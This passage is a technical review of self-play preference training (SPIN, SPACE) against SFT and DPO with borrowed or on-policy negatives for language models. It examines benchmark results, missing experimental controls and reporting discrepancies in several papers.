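The SPACE experiments look better for self-play. Wang and colleagues trained Mistral-7B for two rounds of SPACE on 12,000, 25,000 and 50,000 answers, and ran SFT on 100,000, 200,000 and 400,000. The largest SFT set contained each of the 200,000 answers twice, so it tested repetition rather than more data. SFT leveled off, and SPACE outscored it with much less data. But there was no SFT run on 50,000 answers, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the negatives when the amount of data is equal.

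The lead also looks modest when the two papers' results are compared. They share eight benchmarks and report identical starting scores for Mistral-7B. Its average rises from 47.6 to 49.6 after SFT on 200,000 answers, and to 50.1 after two rounds of SPACE on 50,000. Matching SFT with a quarter of the data is valuable for someone with few good answers, but someone with plenty has less to gain.

These results conflict less than they seem to if self-play is most likely to help once SFT has stopped helping. Repeating Pan and colleagues' experiment from a checkpoint that had already finished SFT on the same answers could test this directly.

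### Fresh and stale negatives

In both the SPIN and the SPACE experiments, extra passes over the first round's negatives gave lower scores than a second round with new negatives. Chen and colleagues conclude that repeated rounds are necessary, and Wang and colleagues attribute the lower scores to the unchanged negatives.

But a new round of SPIN changes three things at once. It brings fresh negatives, it replaces the reference model, and it doubles the data from 50,000 pairs to 100,000. Replacing the reference model can be enough to produce further progress. The formula from Pan and colleagues for the policy that minimizes the DPO loss shows this for the three-answer example used earlier, where the dataset's distribution is (0.30, 0.50, 0.20). After one exact round at $\beta = 5$, the second round can go four ways:

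| Negatives from | Reference model | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Starting model | 0.54 | 0.34 | 0.12 |
| Round 1 policy | Starting model | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| Starting model | Round 1 policy | 0.48 | 0.39 | 0.14 |
| Round 1 policy | Round 1 policy | 0.49 | 0.38 | 0.13 |

The top row shows the result of more passes over the old pairs. The policy stays where it was because it had already reached the minimum for that reference model. Replacing only the negatives moves it slightly farther from the dataset. All the progress comes from replacing the reference model, and with the new one, old negatives bring the policy slightly closer to the dataset than fresh negatives do.

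In this example, the advantage of fresh negatives appears later. With old negatives and a new reference model each round, the policy would match the dataset after five rounds and overshoot it in the sixth. With fresh negatives, the policy moves less each round as it gets closer to the dataset. Real rounds at $\beta = 0.1$ stop long before the minimum, so the example's numbers don't apply to them. But the example does show that the published tests would produce a plateau even if the age of the negatives made no difference.

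The SPACE test isolates the effect of the negatives somewhat better, because each round uses only the latest 50,000 negatives, which keeps the amount of data constant. The reference model still changes between rounds, which is hard to avoid because SPACE's loss is defined with the reference model as the source of the negatives. Replacing one without the other would change the loss's target distribution.

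Another SPACE result suggests that freshness accounts for only part of the second round's gain. On Mistral-7B, using three negatives per prompt in the first round instead of one gave more than 80% of the benefit of a second round, even though all three came from the starting model. This run also put three times as much weight on the negatives, so it isn't a clean control either. Still, variety could plausibly explain some of the gain that the researchers attribute to freshness.

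A proper test would run the second round twice, with the same new reference model and the same number of pairs. One run would use rejected answers from the latest policy, and the other would use rejected answers newly sampled from the starting model. If the old answers were reused instead, the test couldn't separate the effect of the policy's age from the effect of memorizing particular answers.

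### Borrowed negatives

Pan and colleagues' experiments also allow a comparison that they don't draw attention to. They used the same chosen answers for SFT, for DPO with the policy's fresh negatives, and for DPO with four quality tiers of ready-made negatives. For UltraFeedback, these negatives came from other models. For Open Assistant 2, a collection of conversations written by volunteers, many of them came from people. Averaging the five benchmarks gives:

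| Training on the best chosen answers | UltraFeedback | Open Assistant 2 |
|---|---|---|
| SFT alone | 61.6 | 55.2 |
| Fresh own negatives | 62.4 | 55.5 |
| Borrowed, second-best tier | 62.0 | 56.1 |
| Borrowed, medium tier | 62.8 | 56.4 |
| Borrowed, low tier | 62.8 | 56.1 |
| Borrowed, worst tier | 64.3 | 56.6 |

Borrowed negatives beat SFT in all eight cases and beat the policy's own negatives in seven. With the worst tier on UltraFeedback, borrowed negatives beat SFT by 2.6 points, while the policy's own negatives beat it by 0.7. The borrowed negatives did better mainly on MMLU, IFEval and TruthfulQA, but fresh negatives from the policy scored highest on AlpacaEval 2 for this dataset.

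This fits the gradient calculation, in which only the policy's own fresh negatives cancel out on average. This cancellation protects the policy from the squeezing effect but also limits how much the policy can learn from its own negatives.

However, the comparison doesn't control for answer quality. Pan and colleagues don't report reward scores for the policy's fresh answers, which would have improved during training. The worst tier may have worked best simply because its answers were bad.

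Cai and colleagues' programming experiments are closer to a matched comparison, because every rejected program had failed a test and every run used the same chosen programs. Across models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, negatives borrowed from a small model beat further SFT in seven of eight comparisons. Stale negatives from the policy itself beat it in only three, and one of those leads was just 0.1 points. Neither result supports the idea that a negative works better because the policy wrote it.

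### Mixing in some of the policy's own answers

The strongest apparent evidence for on-policy data comes from a different experiment by Pan and colleagues. They took pairs whose chosen answers were the best and replaced 10% of them with pairs that included an answer from the policy. The AlpacaEval 2 score rose from 34.5 to 39.4. When the chosen answers were poor, the same change raised the score only from 25.8 to 27.7.

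| Chosen answers | Share of new pairs | AlpacaEval 2 | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0% | 34.5 | 58.6 | 80.8 |
| Good | 10% | 39.4 | 56.7 | 82.2 |
| Good | 20% | 39.2 | 56.4 | 81.9 |
| Poor | 0% | 25.8 | 56.1 | 79.3 |
| Poor | 10% | 27.7 | 56.2 | 80.0 |
| Poor | 20% | 27.4 | 56.2 | 79.6 |

A gain of 4.9 points from about 4,200 prompts is impressive, but it is hard to attribute to the negatives because the procedure also changed some of the chosen answers. For each prompt, the starting model wrote eight answers and a reward model picked the best. If this answer scored higher than the original chosen answer, it became the new chosen answer and the original became the rejected one. Otherwise, the original stayed chosen and the new answer became the rejected one, so these pairs have an unusually good rejected answer. The samples are also stale, since they all come from the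 model as it was before DPO.

Pan and colleagues say elsewhere that the mixtures kept the same chosen answers, which contradicts this procedure. Their published reward statistics don't show which account is correct. The figures for the 10% mixture with good chosen answers exactly match those for the unmixed data, so they probably describe the data before any replacement.

The results for poor chosen answers also contain a discrepancy. The listed reward average of −4.18 belongs to the medium tier, but the baseline of 25.8 is the low tier's score. The medium tier scored 26.7 without any new pairs. If that is the right baseline, the gain from the 10% mixture is 1.0 point rather than 1.9.

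Pan and colleagues conclude that on-policy data amplifies good chosen answers but can't make up for poor ones. The results fit that, but they don't show whether the chosen or the rejected answers in the new pairs caused the gain. Two further runs could help show this. One would use the policy's answers only as rejected examples, and the other would put answers from a different model through the same best-of-eight selection. It would also help to know why doubling the share of new pairs added nothing and why the TruthfulQA score fell by about two points when the chosen answers were good.

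Tajwar and colleagues found that on-policy sampling and negative examples each help, but they studied methods that use rewards or preference labels. A gain from ranking the policy's samples doesn't show that rejecting all of them would work.

### Newer and larger models

Results on newer models are mostly unfavorable to plain SPIN. In Li and colleagues' 2026 runs on Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-14B and a Mistral-7B model, SFT raised the average score about as much as SPIN. These averages exclude GSM8K and IFEval, so the format problem affects them less.

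Tsai and colleagues ran their experiments in 2024 and published them in 2026. Their Llama 3.1 8B model had a length-controlled win rate against GPT-4o of 31.71% before training, 33.73% after three epochs of SFT and 35.17% with the rule that always prefers the teacher's answer. The corresponding raw win rates were 35.51%, 35.47% and 41.99%. Compared with SFT, the negatives appear at first to add 1.4 points to the length-controlled win rate and 6.5 points to the raw one.

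However, the two methods used different chosen answers. The SFT run used top-rated UltraFeedback answers, many of them from weaker models released in 2023, and the fixed rule used answers from GPT-4o. Better answers in the chosen set could explain the whole difference. Running SFT for too long also lowered the length-controlled rate, to 24.01% after ten epochs.

Tsai and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't run SFT on the teacher's own answers. They cite Sharma and colleagues (2024), who found that much of the apparent gain from AI feedback came from using a weaker model for the SFT answers than for the feedback. Training directly on GPT-4's answers beat the feedback methods in that study.

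They also name a control for the repeated rounds: training once on the first round's pairs, with as many updates as the full method makes. Without it, the gain credited to sampling new answers each round could come from the extra training. The SFT control would be even easier to run, because the team already had a GPT-4o answer to each of its 63,967 prompts.
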